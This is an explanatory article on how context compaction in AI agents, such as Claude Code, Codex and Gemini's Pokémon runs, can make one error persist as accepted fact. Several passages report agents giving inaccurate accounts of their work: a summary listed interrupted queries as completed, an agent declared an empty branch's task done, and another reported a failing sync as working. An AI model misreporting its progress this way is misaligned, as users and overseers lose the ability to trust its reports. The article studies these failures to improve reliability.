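# How context compaction can turn one agent error into accepted fact

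## How agents replace their history with a summary

Context compaction lets an AI agent keep working after the record of its work becomes too long for its language model to read at once. The software around the model replaces the older part of the record with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a language model. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and most other widely used agents do this automatically, sometimes many times in one run.

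A summary can contain a mistake, and it may have replaced the observations that would have exposed that mistake. The agent then works from the mistake, and the next summary builds on it too.

### The agent loop and the context window

An agent is an application that calls a large language model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a small job in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to fix a TypeError, a common programming error, in main.py. Codex sends the model this request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model asks to read the file. The harness, the software that feeds the model its input and carries out its actions, runs the command and appends the file's contents to the history. On the next call, the model reads the longer history, locates a fault on line 42 and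 requests a patch. On the call after that, it requests a test run, and the harness appends the output to the history. This cycle of observation, reasoning and action stops when the model answers without requesting a tool.

The model works only from the text that the harness sends with each call, and the context window limits how much text it can accept. Engineers measure the window in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic offers one million tokens on many of its current Claude models, but file contents, command output and error messages make histories grow quickly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, report that the model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on SWE-rebench, a collection of software-repair tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the total probably counts the same history again each time the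 model rereads it. A single problem might well fit in a million-token window, but an agent that runs for days will still fill one.

Long histories take up space, and models also use very long inputs less effectively, an effect that researchers call context rot. For instance, accuracy drops when the relevant passage sits in the middle of a long text. Li and colleagues add that a model that solves a problem from a clean start often fails after rereading its own earlier flawed reasoning. These are good reasons to discard history, and harnesses usually do so before the context window is full.

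A harness could in principle store the complete history and summarize it again before every call. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that when Claude Fable 5 condenses 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary, each summarization costs $13 and the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. Deployed agents therefore summarize once and reuse the summary in later calls.

### One compaction step in symbols

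Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, write the step as a function:

```
M(t) = C(P, M(t-1), H(t), R(t)),   with M(0) empty
```

Here t numbers the compaction boundaries, the moments at which a summary replaces history. C is the compressor, the model call that writes the summary, and it often goes to the same model that runs the agent. P is the fixed prompt, which holds the standing instructions and the task and which compaction never touches. M(t-1) is the previous summary, H(t) is the history since the last boundary, and R(t) is the latest interaction, an action and its output. The agent then continues from three things:

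```
P, M(t), R(t)
```

H(t) has left the model's view, although the harness commonly keeps a copy on disk. What this does over a long run becomes clear when one writes out the first few boundaries:

```
M(1) = C(P, empty, H(1), R(1))
M(2) = C(P, M(1),  H(2), R(2))
M(3) = C(P, M(2),  H(3), R(3))
```

H(1) appears only in the top line, so an event from that stretch can reach M(3) only if M(1) included it and M(2) kept it. From the second boundary on, every summary is partly a summary of a summary, which is called recursive summarization. Tirmazi and colleagues find this pattern in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor.

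The summary M(t) can keep very little of the history H(t). Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four open models summarize histories of increasing length. The average summary was 48% as long as the original at about 2,000 tokens of input, but only 3% at about 98,000 tokens, because the summaries had only tripled in length while the input had grown 48-fold. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one barely changed this, and repeated calls on an identical history gave summaries that differed in both length and content. The models were fairly small (8 to 120 billion parameters), so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest current systems, but a harness that compacts to free space will still have to discard most of what it compacts.

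### Truncation, clearing and opaque compression

Summarizing is one of several ways to shorten an agent's history, and the others carry different risks. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, offers most of them, and the institute's *Compaction* page uses the term "compaction" for all of them.

Truncation drops older messages and leaves the rest unchanged. Inspect's version keeps 80% of the conversation by default, along with the instructions and the original input. Clearing is more selective and removes the results of old tool calls, such as the text of a file the agent read, but by default leaves the calls themselves visible. Anthropic intends it for results that the agent can fetch again. Some products combine methods. Claude Code, for example, tries measures that take less compute, such as shrinking large tool outputs, before it asks for a summary.

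Tirmazi and colleagues distinguish methods that select existing text, such as truncation and clearing, from summarization, which generates new text that may contain words found nowhere in the history. Selection therefore cannot introduce a false statement, but it can bias the record, because clearing removes what the environment returned and keeps what the agent wrote about it. For example, an agent's remark that a test passed can remain after the output showing that it failed is cleared.

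Opaque compression takes place on the provider's servers. OpenAI returns an encrypted item, which people are not meant to read, that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next call. The new context can also include some earlier items unchanged. An agent's developer could check a plain summary for statements that have no basis in the history, but nobody outside the provider can check the encrypted item this way.

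### What four agents keep word for word

Published descriptions of individual products vary widely in quality. Anthropic gives specifics for Claude Code, and *Compaction*, the manual page for the open-source agent OpenClaw, goes into great detail. That page also describes the format Codex uses under a ChatGPT login, which consists of retained user messages plus an opaque checkpoint. Gemini CLI is a coding tool separate from the harness behind the Gemini Pokémon runs. Google's *Gemini CLI core* describes its compression as "designed to be lossless in terms of the information conveyed", an ambitious aim given the ratios that Cim and colleagues measured. The table's entry for Gemini CLI is based instead on *Gemini CLI context compression*, an outline of the source code by sam-saffron-jarvis from March 2026. It labels the operation "Extract + Tail", which suggests that a recent stretch of conversation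 follows the summary unchanged.

| Agent | What the new context holds besides the summary | Do user messages survive word for word? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most startup instructions; up to five files, reread from disk | No, the summary replaces the conversation |
| Codex | Retained user messages | Yes, at least the recent ones |
| Gemini CLI | Apparently a recent tail of the conversation | Apparently only those in the tail |
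| OpenClaw | Recent messages with their tool results; a copy of the active request; a quoted record of recent user messages | Recent ones, within size limits |

Codex's compaction method has changed over time. In the commit that first added the feature, *feat: context compaction*, Codex built the new conversation from the summary and all previous user messages. According to a later third-party guide, *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), Codex limits the user messages to the most recent 20,000 tokens and discards the agent's replies and all tool results. Accounts also differ on the form of the summary. The guide describes an opaque item for OpenAI's models and a plain-text summary for others, while Tirmazi and colleagues, who examined version 0.125.0, describe one mechanism for every model.

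Two of the designs offer some protection against a bad summary. Claude Code rereads the most recently changed files from disk, so if the summary is wrong about one of them, the next call can include the file's actual text alongside the error. For files over 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. OpenClaw uses ordinary code, not a model, to append a record of up to 6,000 characters that quotes recent user messages, the most-referenced identifiers and the agent's last replies. Each compaction builds this record anew instead of summarizing the old one, so the quotations do not pass through repeated summaries.

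Neither measure does much to preserve older tool outputs, and as far as these descriptions show, none of the four agents keeps those in full. OpenClaw normally cuts a long tool result to 2,000 characters, taken from its beginning and end, before the compressor reads it. In a long unattended run, the user may have written only one message, with everything else coming from the environment. Keeping the user's words then preserves the goal, but the agent depends on the summary for the facts about what happened along the way.

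### How a claim becomes canonical

A canonical claim is one that later steps take as given while the context no longer holds the evidence needed to test it. It can be true or false, and the two look the same to the agent. Once the history is gone, as Min and Chen observe, the agent cannot tell whether the environment established an entry or the compressor made it up. Most canonical claims in a working agent are presumably true, and an agent that rechecked all of them would get little else done.

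Take the TypeError job again, with an invented continuation. The patch to line 42 was wrong, and the tests still fail with the same error. The agent then opens another file, and the history reaches the compaction threshold. Four steps turn the mistake into a canonical claim:

1. **The compressor writes a false entry.** The summary contains the line "Fixed the TypeError in main.py." The compressor may have copied this from a premature remark by the agent, or composed it in answer to its instructions; 21 of the 29 compaction prompts that Min and Chen collected ask for decisions or next steps.
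2. **The refuting evidence drops out.** The failed test output belonged to H(1), and M(1) does not mention it. The latest interaction, which does survive word for word, is the opening of the other file.
3. **Later steps act on the entry.** The agent starts on the next feature. When a related failure turns up, it looks for the cause everywhere except in main.py.
4. **Later summaries copy the entry.** At the second boundary the compressor reads M(1), finds the bug listed as fixed, and carries the line into M(2).

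A better compressor at the second boundary would not be enough, because the formula's inputs are P, M(1), H(2) and R(2), and none of them contains the old test output. Even a flawless compressor could reject the entry only if an observation made after the first boundary gave it grounds to. OpenClaw's instructions also somewhat favor keeping the entry, since they direct the compressor to keep the facts of the previous summary when a history is too long for it to read whole.

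An agent may still discover an error in its summary, for example by rerunning the tests for an unrelated reason. Min and Chen's claim that all later steps treat whatever the summary contains as established is therefore too strong if taken to hold without exception. But an agent that has recorded the bug as fixed has little reason to run that particular test, so acting on the claim also makes it less likely to see the evidence against it again.

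## What happened in the Pokémon-playing runs

The best-known public example of an agent pursuing a false claim for hours comes from a video game. In March 2025, Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, began streaming Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a 1990s Game Boy game. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), Google's technical report on the model family, describes how the agent went wrong and calls one kind of failure "context poisoning".

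In Pokémon Blue, the player explores a connected world, trains captured creatures, wins badges from eight gym leaders and then defeats the champion. Many routes stay closed until the player has a particular item or ability, which may be several towns away. So an agent needs an accurate record of what it has done and what it still needs, and after a few hours most of that record exists only in its summaries.

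### The Gemini harness

On each turn, Zhang's harness sent the model a screenshot and data from the game's memory, such as the player's position and the condition of the party (the Pokémon the player carries). The model responded with button presses, or passed a difficult route or puzzle to another instance of Gemini with a specialized prompt. The model read the Game Boy screen poorly. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the agent played about as well, so it was working mostly from text.

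The Gemini Team lists what that text contained, and Zhang's *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his page about the project, adds some detail.

| Text in the agent's context | Where it comes from | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Position, party and explored map | The game's memory | As the game changes |
| Recent actions | The agent's own turns | Cleared every 100 turns |
| Summaries | A language model | A new one every 100 turns; existing ones compressed again every 1,000 |
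| Goals (primary, secondary, tertiary and several others, such as contingency plans) | The agent | Whenever the agent changes them |
| Criticism of the play | A second instance of Gemini | Every 25 turns |

If a guard turns the agent away at turn 40, the exchange stays in the context until turn 100, when a summary replaces it. By turn 1,000, ten such summaries have built up, and a further compression shortens them. After that, the agent's only record of the guard is a summary of a summary. This process rewrites entries less often than the recursive summarization in most coding agents, since an entry can stay unchanged for 900 turns.

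Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts a million tokens, so Zhang could have cleared the history far less often, but he summarized it to reduce the number of input tokens. The Gemini Team found another reason to keep the context short. Once it grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. An agent with its full history might therefore have got stuck too, although the team calls this observation anecdotal.

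### The search for TEA

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys fresh water, soda pop or lemonade from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants an item called TEA, which does not exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini nevertheless treated TEA as the requirement at several points, and spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or hand it over.

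The Gemini Team attributes the mistake to the model's knowledge of other Pokémon games. One likely reason it persisted through hours of failure is that the game offers very little direct evidence against it. The guard is thirsty in both versions, so his request for a drink is consistent with needing TEA. The evidence against the claim consists of many failed searches, each of which rules out only one place.

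The harness could not easily supply the missing information. If the agent had been wrong about its position, the next turn's data would have contradicted it, but the Gemini Team mentions no comparable field for what a guard wants. The map counted the agent's visits to each tile, which could show that it had already walked through a shop but not what it had been looking for there.

A summary could easily make this worse. The line "still need to find TEA" would fairly describe what the agent was doing but omit nearly all the evidence against the claim. The Gemini Team prints none of Gemini's summaries, so whether they contained such a line is a guess.

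### Context poisoning and the critic

The Gemini Team treats TEA as one of several fixations and traces them to two parts of the harness, the agent's goal-setting and the critic. They reserve "context poisoning" for an especially bad form, in which misinformation about the game state has spread to many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary. They write that this can take a very long time to undo. Until then, the agent may pursue impossible or irrelevant goals and keep repeating the same incorrect statement.

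In one example, a guard was blocking an entrance, and the agent proposed walking into a house and back out, after which "hopefully the guard who is blocking the entrance might move". In another, the agent would use a "black-out" strategy, deliberately causing every Pokémon in its party to faint instead of trying to leave the area on foot. When this happens, the game moves the player to the nearest Pokémon Center and takes half the player's money.

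A claim with several copies would be hard to remove. In a hypothetical case, the agent gives up on TEA and deletes it from its goals, but an older summary still lists TEA as the next requirement. The critic reads that summary and recommends finding TEA, so the agent restores the goal, and the next summary records it again. Every step in this sequence is possible under Zhang's harness.

The critic was supposed to point out hallucinations, among other things, but it was poorly placed to notice this kind. According to the Gemini Team, it observed the same context as the player, so it started from the same goals and summaries. It was also the same model, with the same training data. Each critique included a "Walkthrough" of what to do next, which Zhang warns on his page came from Gemini's training data and was often incorrect or incomplete. He had considered giving the critic a real walkthrough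 but decided that this would be unfair. A model that confuses Blue with FireRed while playing can also confuse them while criticizing, and the agent then gets the same mistake back as advice.

Neither Zhang nor the Gemini Team reports how many errors the critic caught. The critic may well have prevented more fixations than it caused, since a viewer would hardly notice that it had prevented a long search.

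### The second run took half as long

Zhang's first run was also his development run, and he changed the harness whenever the agent had trouble. He then froze the design and started again. He cut short an attempt that began on May 17 and restarted on May 22 so the agent could play alongside a new Claude run.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Start | March 28, 2025 | May 22, 2025 |
| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental 03-25 | Preview 05-06 |
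| Harness | Changed during play | Fixed |
| Instruction to disregard prior game knowledge | No | Yes |
| Attempts needed in the Safari Zone | 17 | 5 |
| Time to finish | 813 hours | 406.5 hours |

For the second run, the prompt directed the model to act as a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events, item locations and where Pokémon appear. The Gemini Team thinks this worked at least partly, because the agent avoided several hallucinations from other games. They do not say whether TEA was one of them. They also suspect the instruction hurt the agent in a few critical places where correct knowledge of the game would have helped.

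The halved time doesn't show how many hours fixations had added to the first run, because other differences between the runs could each have changed the total by many hours. The second run had a newer model and a finished harness, including a tool for boulder puzzles that Zhang had added late in the first run. Other differences put the second run at a disadvantage. The agent took a detour through the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon and probably the hardest in the game, and it received no help, whereas in the first run Zhang had once told it to talk to a particular character twice.

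### How much did the summaries contribute?

*DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), a commentary on the Google report, uses TEA as its example of a hallucination that could enter the goals list and poison the context. That reading is reasonable, but the Gemini Team never says that TEA appeared in a summary. They connect it with goal-setting and the critic, neither of which requires compaction. A false item in a goals list could direct the agent even if its entire history were still available.

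The training data makes the cause harder to identify. If the TEA claim persisted because it was in a summary, deleting it from the context should have ended the search. But the model may instead have recalled the claim from its training data each time it met the thirsty guard, in which case it would have repeated the mistake even with a clean context. The phrase "at several points" is consistent with both explanations.

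The instruction to disregard prior knowledge comes closest to testing whether training data or the summaries were the main problem. It targeted knowledge from training and left the summaries in place, and the agent apparently made fewer mistakes of this kind. This is some evidence that training data was the main problem, although the model and harness had also changed. The two causes can also work together, because a model needs to make the mistake only once if the summary then preserves it.

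A proper test would have run the same agent with and without summaries. The Gemini Team reports no such comparison, although Zhang tried removing the images and the team compared different Gemini models in the same harness. The results would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the agent tends to repeat itself in long contexts. The goals list and the critic would have been easier to test, since Zhang could have switched off either one and left the rest alone.

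The agent may have adopted the black-out strategy without any false entry in its summary. When the party's health ran low, the agent's reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or escape, and at times it stopped using its pathfinding tool. The Gemini Team calls this "agent panic". Fainting on purpose is one way to escape and heal, so the agent might have chosen it during one of these episodes.

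It is also unknown how often any of this happened. The Gemini Team calls fixations "not an uncommon occurrence" but doesn't say how many episodes there were or what share of the playing time they took up.

The agent did eventually recover, since it finished the game twice. It could also abandon a failing approach. On the Cycling Road, a slope that pushes the player south, a timing limitation in the harness trapped it on one tile. It tried walking, an escape rope and the move Dig. Each failed immediately, leaving fewer options to try, and after four hours it thought of using Fly, which carries the player to another town. A search for an item that does not exist gives no such immediate feedback, because there is always another building to check.

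### Claude's summaries and its knowledge file

Claude Plays Pokémon, which inspired Zhang's project, keeps more of its memory in notes the agent writes for itself. David Hershey of Anthropic runs the project, in which Claude plays Pokémon Red. According to *Claude plays Pokemon*, a description of the harness, the conversation history far exceeds Claude's 200,000-token context window. When the history passes a set number of turns, the harness prompts Claude to write a detailed summary of recent progress. Claude also maintains a knowledge base outside the conversation. For example, when Claude first enters a Pokémon Center, it might open its file on that town and add the building's coordinates, according to *The blackout strategy*.

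A false line in such a file can become accepted as fact without any recursive summarization, because it stays there until Claude has a reason to change it. The same design makes errors easier to repair if Claude notices them, because it can correct one line without rewriting the rest.

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* estimates that Claude took about 140 hours and 35,000 actions to win three badges in one early run, while an average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours. It attributes much of the difficulty to poor memory, even though Claude had a knowledge base and a second Claude instance helped maintain it.

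One viewer of the early stream reported a much worse outcome than the search for TEA. The viewer said the first run ended because the knowledge base had filled almost entirely with false statements about Claude's progress and how to get further, and Claude had become fixed on exploring one area. If that is accurate, it is the clearest case from these runs of false notes misdirecting an agent's work. But it is a recollection, and the false notes were in Claude's own files, so it is better evidence about persistent notes than about compaction.

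The same viewer also saw the opposite problem. Claude would record that it had thoroughly checked a wall and found no way through, then try the wall again the next time it passed. It also seemed drawn to the places its notes mentioned most often, which is a poor way to explore. Writing a conclusion down therefore does not guarantee that the agent will accept it later. A note that a route is closed may even lead the agent back there, simply because the note mentions the place.

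*On getting unstuck* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, when asked about its favorite moments of being stuck in Pokémon Red, said the common theme was that it had written down a false belief and then proceeded as though it were true. This closely matches the viewer's account, but it may not be independent evidence, because Opus 4.7 has no memory of playing those games and was presumably drawing on what people had written about them.

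### Do newer models still get stuck?

Newer models still make this kind of error, although they recover more often. Zhang later raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Crystal, a sequel with 16 badges. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 and beat the game's hidden final opponent in 17 days, using 1.88 billion tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges by then. Zhang projected that it would need 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens to achieve the same result, about four times as long and eight times as many tokens.

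In two episodes from that race, Gemini 3 Pro acted on false beliefs about the game. It assumed that the in-game radio responded to left and right, when it needed up and down, and lost hours in a loop because it did not test the assumption. In the eighth gym, it got stuck on a boulder puzzle because the data from the game's memory did not show which boulders had already fallen. It escaped when it looked at the screenshots and saw that the puzzle was not in the state it had inferred.

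Quantum Zeitgeist does not trace either error through the agent's summaries, so both may have been ordinary reasoning mistakes. The boulder puzzle is still a useful example of correction because the agent found the answer in a source it had been neglecting, without needing to recover anything from its old history. The agent could have checked the radio just as easily by pressing a different button once.

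Claude improved in similar ways. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 was stuck in Silph Co., an office building with many floors, at 48,000 steps. It got out and won all eight badges, but at 230,000 steps it was stuck again, on the boulder puzzles of Victory Road, near the end of the game. The author says it notices and leaves loops more often than earlier models did, but still gets "pretty stuck" and depends heavily on its notes, so a bad note could presumably still waste a lot of its time.

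Other completed runs are less informative. GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps, but harnesses differ in what they count as a step and in how much they help the model. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* makes the same objection to comparing the Claude and Gemini streams, which ran under different conditions.

Anthropic has since announced that Claude Fable 5 completed the game from screenshots alone, without maps or data from the game's memory. Earlier models read the screen badly, so this would be a big step. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) points out that Anthropic published no harness code, step count or number of attempts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Fable 5 avoided false notes, corrected them, or eventually succeeded despite them.

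All successes in the classic games also call for caution, because the models may already know how to progress through them. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tested how well frontier models knew the steps needed to progress through several Pokémon games. The models recalled the steps for Red and Crystal almost perfectly, but fewer than 30% of the steps for fan-made versions. An agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash quickly obtained its first Pokémon in Crystal but never obtained one in Prism, a fan-made game.

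Failing that early probably has little to do with summaries. But judging by the recall figures, a current model would rarely make the TEA mistake, because it can recall what the guard in the original game wants. A smooth run through Pokémon Red is therefore weak evidence that the model would stop relying on a false claim already in its summary. A fan-made game would be a better test, because the model would have to learn the rules as it plays.

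The harnesses have changed along with the models. milkkarten (2026), an author of the paper *Continual Harness*, recounts in a forum post of the same name that a person edited the Gemini harness in the early runs, but by Crystal the model was doing much of this itself, for example by writing truth tables for puzzles and saving tricks for reuse. A model that does this can also save a mistaken procedure. A later post, *Continual Harness: An Efficient Self-Improving Agent on ARC-AGI-3*, describes a version for a different set of games, in which a separate model call rereads the raw record of play before updating the agent's memory. That call can check entries against old observations, which was impossible once Zhang's original harness had cleared them. The post names stronger auditing of evidence as the next step.

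## How a false claim gets into the summary

Gemini's belief about TEA probably came from its training data, so a compressor could have passed it on by summarizing accurately. A compressor can also introduce a false claim by recording a real observation as more certain or complete than it was, or by adding a plan or interpretation that appears nowhere in the history. A better compressor would make fewer of these errors, but even a faithful summary would include the agent's own mistakes.

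### Mistakes the agent had already made

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had twelve models summarize the same agent histories, each to about a tenth of its length. One fixed agent then continued the task from each summary. Because every model summarized identical histories, comparing the summaries shows which errors the agent had already made and which a summarizing model added.

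One web-search question required the agent to name a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. The new school's town has a history going back to the second half of the 19th century. In its second round of searches, the agent added "gold rush town" to a query, apparently guessing at the kind of town, and it used the idea in most of its later searches. The question never mentions gold, but all twelve summaries treated the gold rush as part of the task, even though the original question was still in the agent's context.

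Nine continuations settled on Columba Catholic College in the gold-rush town of Charters Towers, although three schools had merged to form it, not two. One continuation looked at mining towns and found the correct school, Veritas College, in Springs, South Africa. So the agent's guess may have misled most of the continuations and helped one.

An agent can drop a wrong lead more easily when the summary marks it as unconfirmed. In another task, the agent had spent about thirty rounds trying to confirm that Dana G. Smith, a New York Times writer, had won a certain award. She was the wrong journalist. All twelve summaries listed her as the current candidate and the award as unconfirmed. Every continuation soon dropped her and found the right journalist, though most later failed for a different reason.

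### Real observations with the wrong status

Some compressors added an error of their own to the school task. Just before the boundary, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Warrnambool, which formed in 1991 from a girls' school and a boys' school. But "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, and the town fits the question poorly. With its full history available, the agent did not accept Emmanuel and found the right school 31 actions later. Three of the twelve compressors recorded Emmanuel as the answer, one of them under the heading "Answer Identified". Continuations from two of these summaries submitted the wrong school after two actions.

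Four summaries included accurate caveats about Emmanuel, and the agent then searched for longer but still submitted a wrong school. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and in one case the agent reached it by finding a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

A compressor can also make a settled question look unresolved. In a task about a clinical trial, the agent had rejected an article because it had eight authors and the question required seven. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Four either listed the article as excluded or noted the discrepancy without recommending another check, and the agent succeeded in all four continuations. The other eight left open whether the article qualified, and in five of those continuations the agent used all 39 of its allowed actions checking it again.

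CompAct-Bench uses the term "premature commitment" for a summary that presents something as settled when the history left it unresolved. The term excludes cases where the agent was already confident. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the errors, and researchers manually reviewed a subset. They found at least one premature commitment in 56.7% of the failures where the agent stopped early and 46.0% of those where it ran out of actions.

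The model checked each summary against a list of about 28 items and gave it a positive label if it found even one error, which makes high percentages more likely. The team reports the rates only for failed runs, so premature commitments may be nearly as common in successful ones.

### Claude Code and the interrupted script

Tamba (2026), in *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, describes a status error during ordinary use of Claude Code. On July 11, 2026, Tamba was using it to send a series of queries to an external service. The account runs as follows:

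1. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.7, started a Python script that would send the queries and save the results in a JSON file.
2. The first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal.
3. The system's timeout killed the script before it could save the results. The script ended with exit code 143, which means that it had received a signal to terminate.
4. The compaction summary listed A1 and A2 as completed and included specific values from the responses.
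5. A new session, running Opus 4.6, received this summary and treated both results as confirmed data.
6. Tamba mentioned the results in a separate Claude chat, which also accepted them.
7. Tamba then opened the output file. It contained 11 attempts, all of which had failed with an HTTP 400 error, meaning that the service had rejected the request as invalid.

Tamba calls the results fabricated, which seems too strong. By the same account, the service returned answers to A1 and A2, so the values in the summary may well have been accurate. The error was listing the two queries as completed without mentioning that the script had stopped before saving anything. Without that information, the next session couldn't tell that it should run the queries again.

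It is also unclear where the 11 failed attempts in the file came from. If the timeout killed the script before it could write its results, either the entries came from somewhere else, perhaps another run, or the script had saved some of them earlier. Tamba does not say which. If the entries came from the same run and included A1 and A2, the file would contradict the terminal output, and the original observation would be in doubt.

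Tamba argues that Claude Code's compaction ignores exit codes and so treats terminal output as if the script had saved it. That would explain the summary, but Tamba acknowledges that the public documentation isn't detailed enough to confirm it. The compressor may never have received the exit code, in which case the harness would need fixing, or it may have received the exit code and left it out, in which case its instructions would need fixing.

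The evidence comes from one author and one main incident, on one Windows setup. Tamba reports three more failures from the same two days and calls them "structurally identical", but none of them clearly involves a compaction summary. In one, a database synchronization had been failing silently for twenty days, but the model saw no error in its context and so reported that the synchronization was working. The model relied too much on its context, which can happen without compaction. The chat's acceptance of the results is even weaker evidence, since Tamba had presented them as established.

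Tamba describes how to reproduce the failure but reports no repeated trials. An informal test suggested that Codex could tell completed runs from interrupted ones by checking the files, but the test was a single short session, and Tamba has since deleted the records.

### Similar reports from other users

The closest parallel is in a developer's post, *my ai agent didnt do anything*. An agent resumed an interrupted coding task, trusted its half-finished to-do list and declared the work complete, but the branch where its code should have been was empty. The list had the same effect as Tamba's summary, though a compressor may not have been involved.

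Codex users describe related problems. In *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user asks that every compaction preserve the status of each kind of test (passed, failed or not run), and that Codex stop describing tests that use only simulated components as "live". A summary that turned a simulated pass into a live one would contain much the same error as Tamba's. *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery* suggests that the information may often still be available, but that the agent does not compare it with the summary. Unverified assumptions after compaction are also a complaint in the essay *The most hated part of Claude Code is compaction. But why?*

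It is often hard to tell which software caused a failure like this. In *Cursor's Conversation Summarization BUG*, a user reported fabricated summaries and blamed the coding tool Cursor, because the AI had given that explanation. A reply on Cursor's forum called the explanation incorrect and attributed the summaries to Claude Code. The user then said they had been using Cursor's own command-line tool, which left the cause unclear.

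Forgetfulness in a long session can also have causes other than summaries. Anthropic traced one set of complaints about Claude Code to a bug that kept removing the model's earlier reasoning from later requests. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had chosen its actions. To a user, this could easily look like a bad summary. The reports make it plausible that other people have had Tamba's problem, but they are too few and too vague to show how common it is.

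### Plans that the compressor writes itself

Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from official repositories and documentation, excluding Claude Code's because Anthropic does not publish it. Most of the prompts ask for more than a record of events, with 18 asking for decisions and 17 for remaining work. Codex's prompt asks for "clear next steps", and Gemini CLI's asks for "the IMMEDIATE next step". An environment output can show that a test failed, but it usually cannot show what the agent should do next, so the compressor has to infer it. The agent later reads that inference alongside the facts.

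Min and Chen then examined the summaries that OpenClaw's compressor wrote on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent performs tasks for a user in simulated apps. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both agent and compressor and attempted each of 90 tasks three times, which produced 667 summaries. A judging model, Jev, estimated the probability that each entry contained information from an environment output or the previous summary. Min and Chen counted entries below 50% as unsupported.

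| Section of the OpenClaw summary | Share unsupported | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pending user asks | 86.1% | 1,384 |
| Open TODOs | 67.7% | 2,600 |
| Decisions | 21.0% | 4,270 |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% | 4,183 |
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% | 14,444 |
| Whole summary | 17.9% | 26,881 |

The compressor nearly always had a source for names, numbers and file paths, but much less often for plans. The figure for pending user asks looks worse than it is, because Min and Chen do not count the user's instruction as a source. They exclude it because it stays in the agent's context anyway. OpenClaw puts that instruction at the top of the pending user asks section in every summary, so about half of the 1,384 entries may just repeat it.

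Counting the previous summary as a source can make the measured share of unsupported entries too low. If the compressor invents an entry and copies it into the next summary, the copy counts as supported. At the first compaction, when there was no previous summary to copy from, 29.2% of entries were unsupported.

### What the failed runs acted on

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen excluded 9 of these because the benchmark's own solution wrongly compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes. In 29 of the remaining 35, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Environment outputs supported 4 of those entries, contradicted 3, and gave no support for the other 22.

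| Type of failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten constraint | 15 | A friend has requested certain movie titles. The summary lists sending "the comma-separated movie list" as a task, and the agent sends every title. |
| Invented deliverable | 5 | The user wants a refund. The summary adds a step to report the transaction, and the agent submits its number as an answer that the task does not expect. |
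| Contradicted state | 3 | The summary gives $531 for one roommate, which differs from the transactions the agent retrieved. |
| Earlier choice carried forward, or partial result presented as complete | 6 | |
| No summary entry involved | 6 | |

Most of these failures are rewritten constraints or invented deliverables, both of which come from the compressor's own inferences. The smaller groups include misrecorded observations and mistakes the agent made before compaction.

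In another AppWorld task, a small change of wording led to a failure. The user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The log listed yes or no for each habit, so the agent needed to change meditation to "no". The compressor instead recorded a decision to omit meditation, and the agent's next action deleted the line. The task failed in two of three runs. In the third, the agent succeeded even though its summary contained the same entry.

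The user's actual words had stayed in the context throughout, so the agent could have noticed the difference. When Min and Chen filtered the entry out of the summary, the agent went back to the instruction and succeeded in all three runs. Three runs per condition is very few, but filtering out an entry gives more direct evidence of its influence on the outcome than tracing a failure backward does.

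An agent that has just lost most of its history will usually act on its summary, whether the run succeeds or fails. Min and Chen traced only the failed runs, so the figure of 29 out of 35 does not show that the entries caused the failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a task may fail after compaction even if compaction did not contribute to the failure.

The 35 runs also came from only ten groups of similar tasks, and nine of the runs came from one group. When each combination of task group and failure type is counted once, the agent followed an entry in 15 of 19 cases. Language models did the tracing, although two independent rounds agreed on whether each failing action followed an entry. Min and Chen triggered compaction at 4,096 tokens, far below normal settings, so that it would happen within short tasks.

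### Unsupported entries are usually correct

In the TypeError job, the entry "Next, run the tests" might be good advice even if no output supports it. Min and Chen sampled 300 decisions and TODOs and had language models label whether each one was supported and whether it was correct. An entry counted as correct if following it would not violate any of the benchmark's checks. Of the supported entries, 92.2% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the unsupported ones. Only 24 entries were incorrect, which is too few to detect a modest difference between the two groups.

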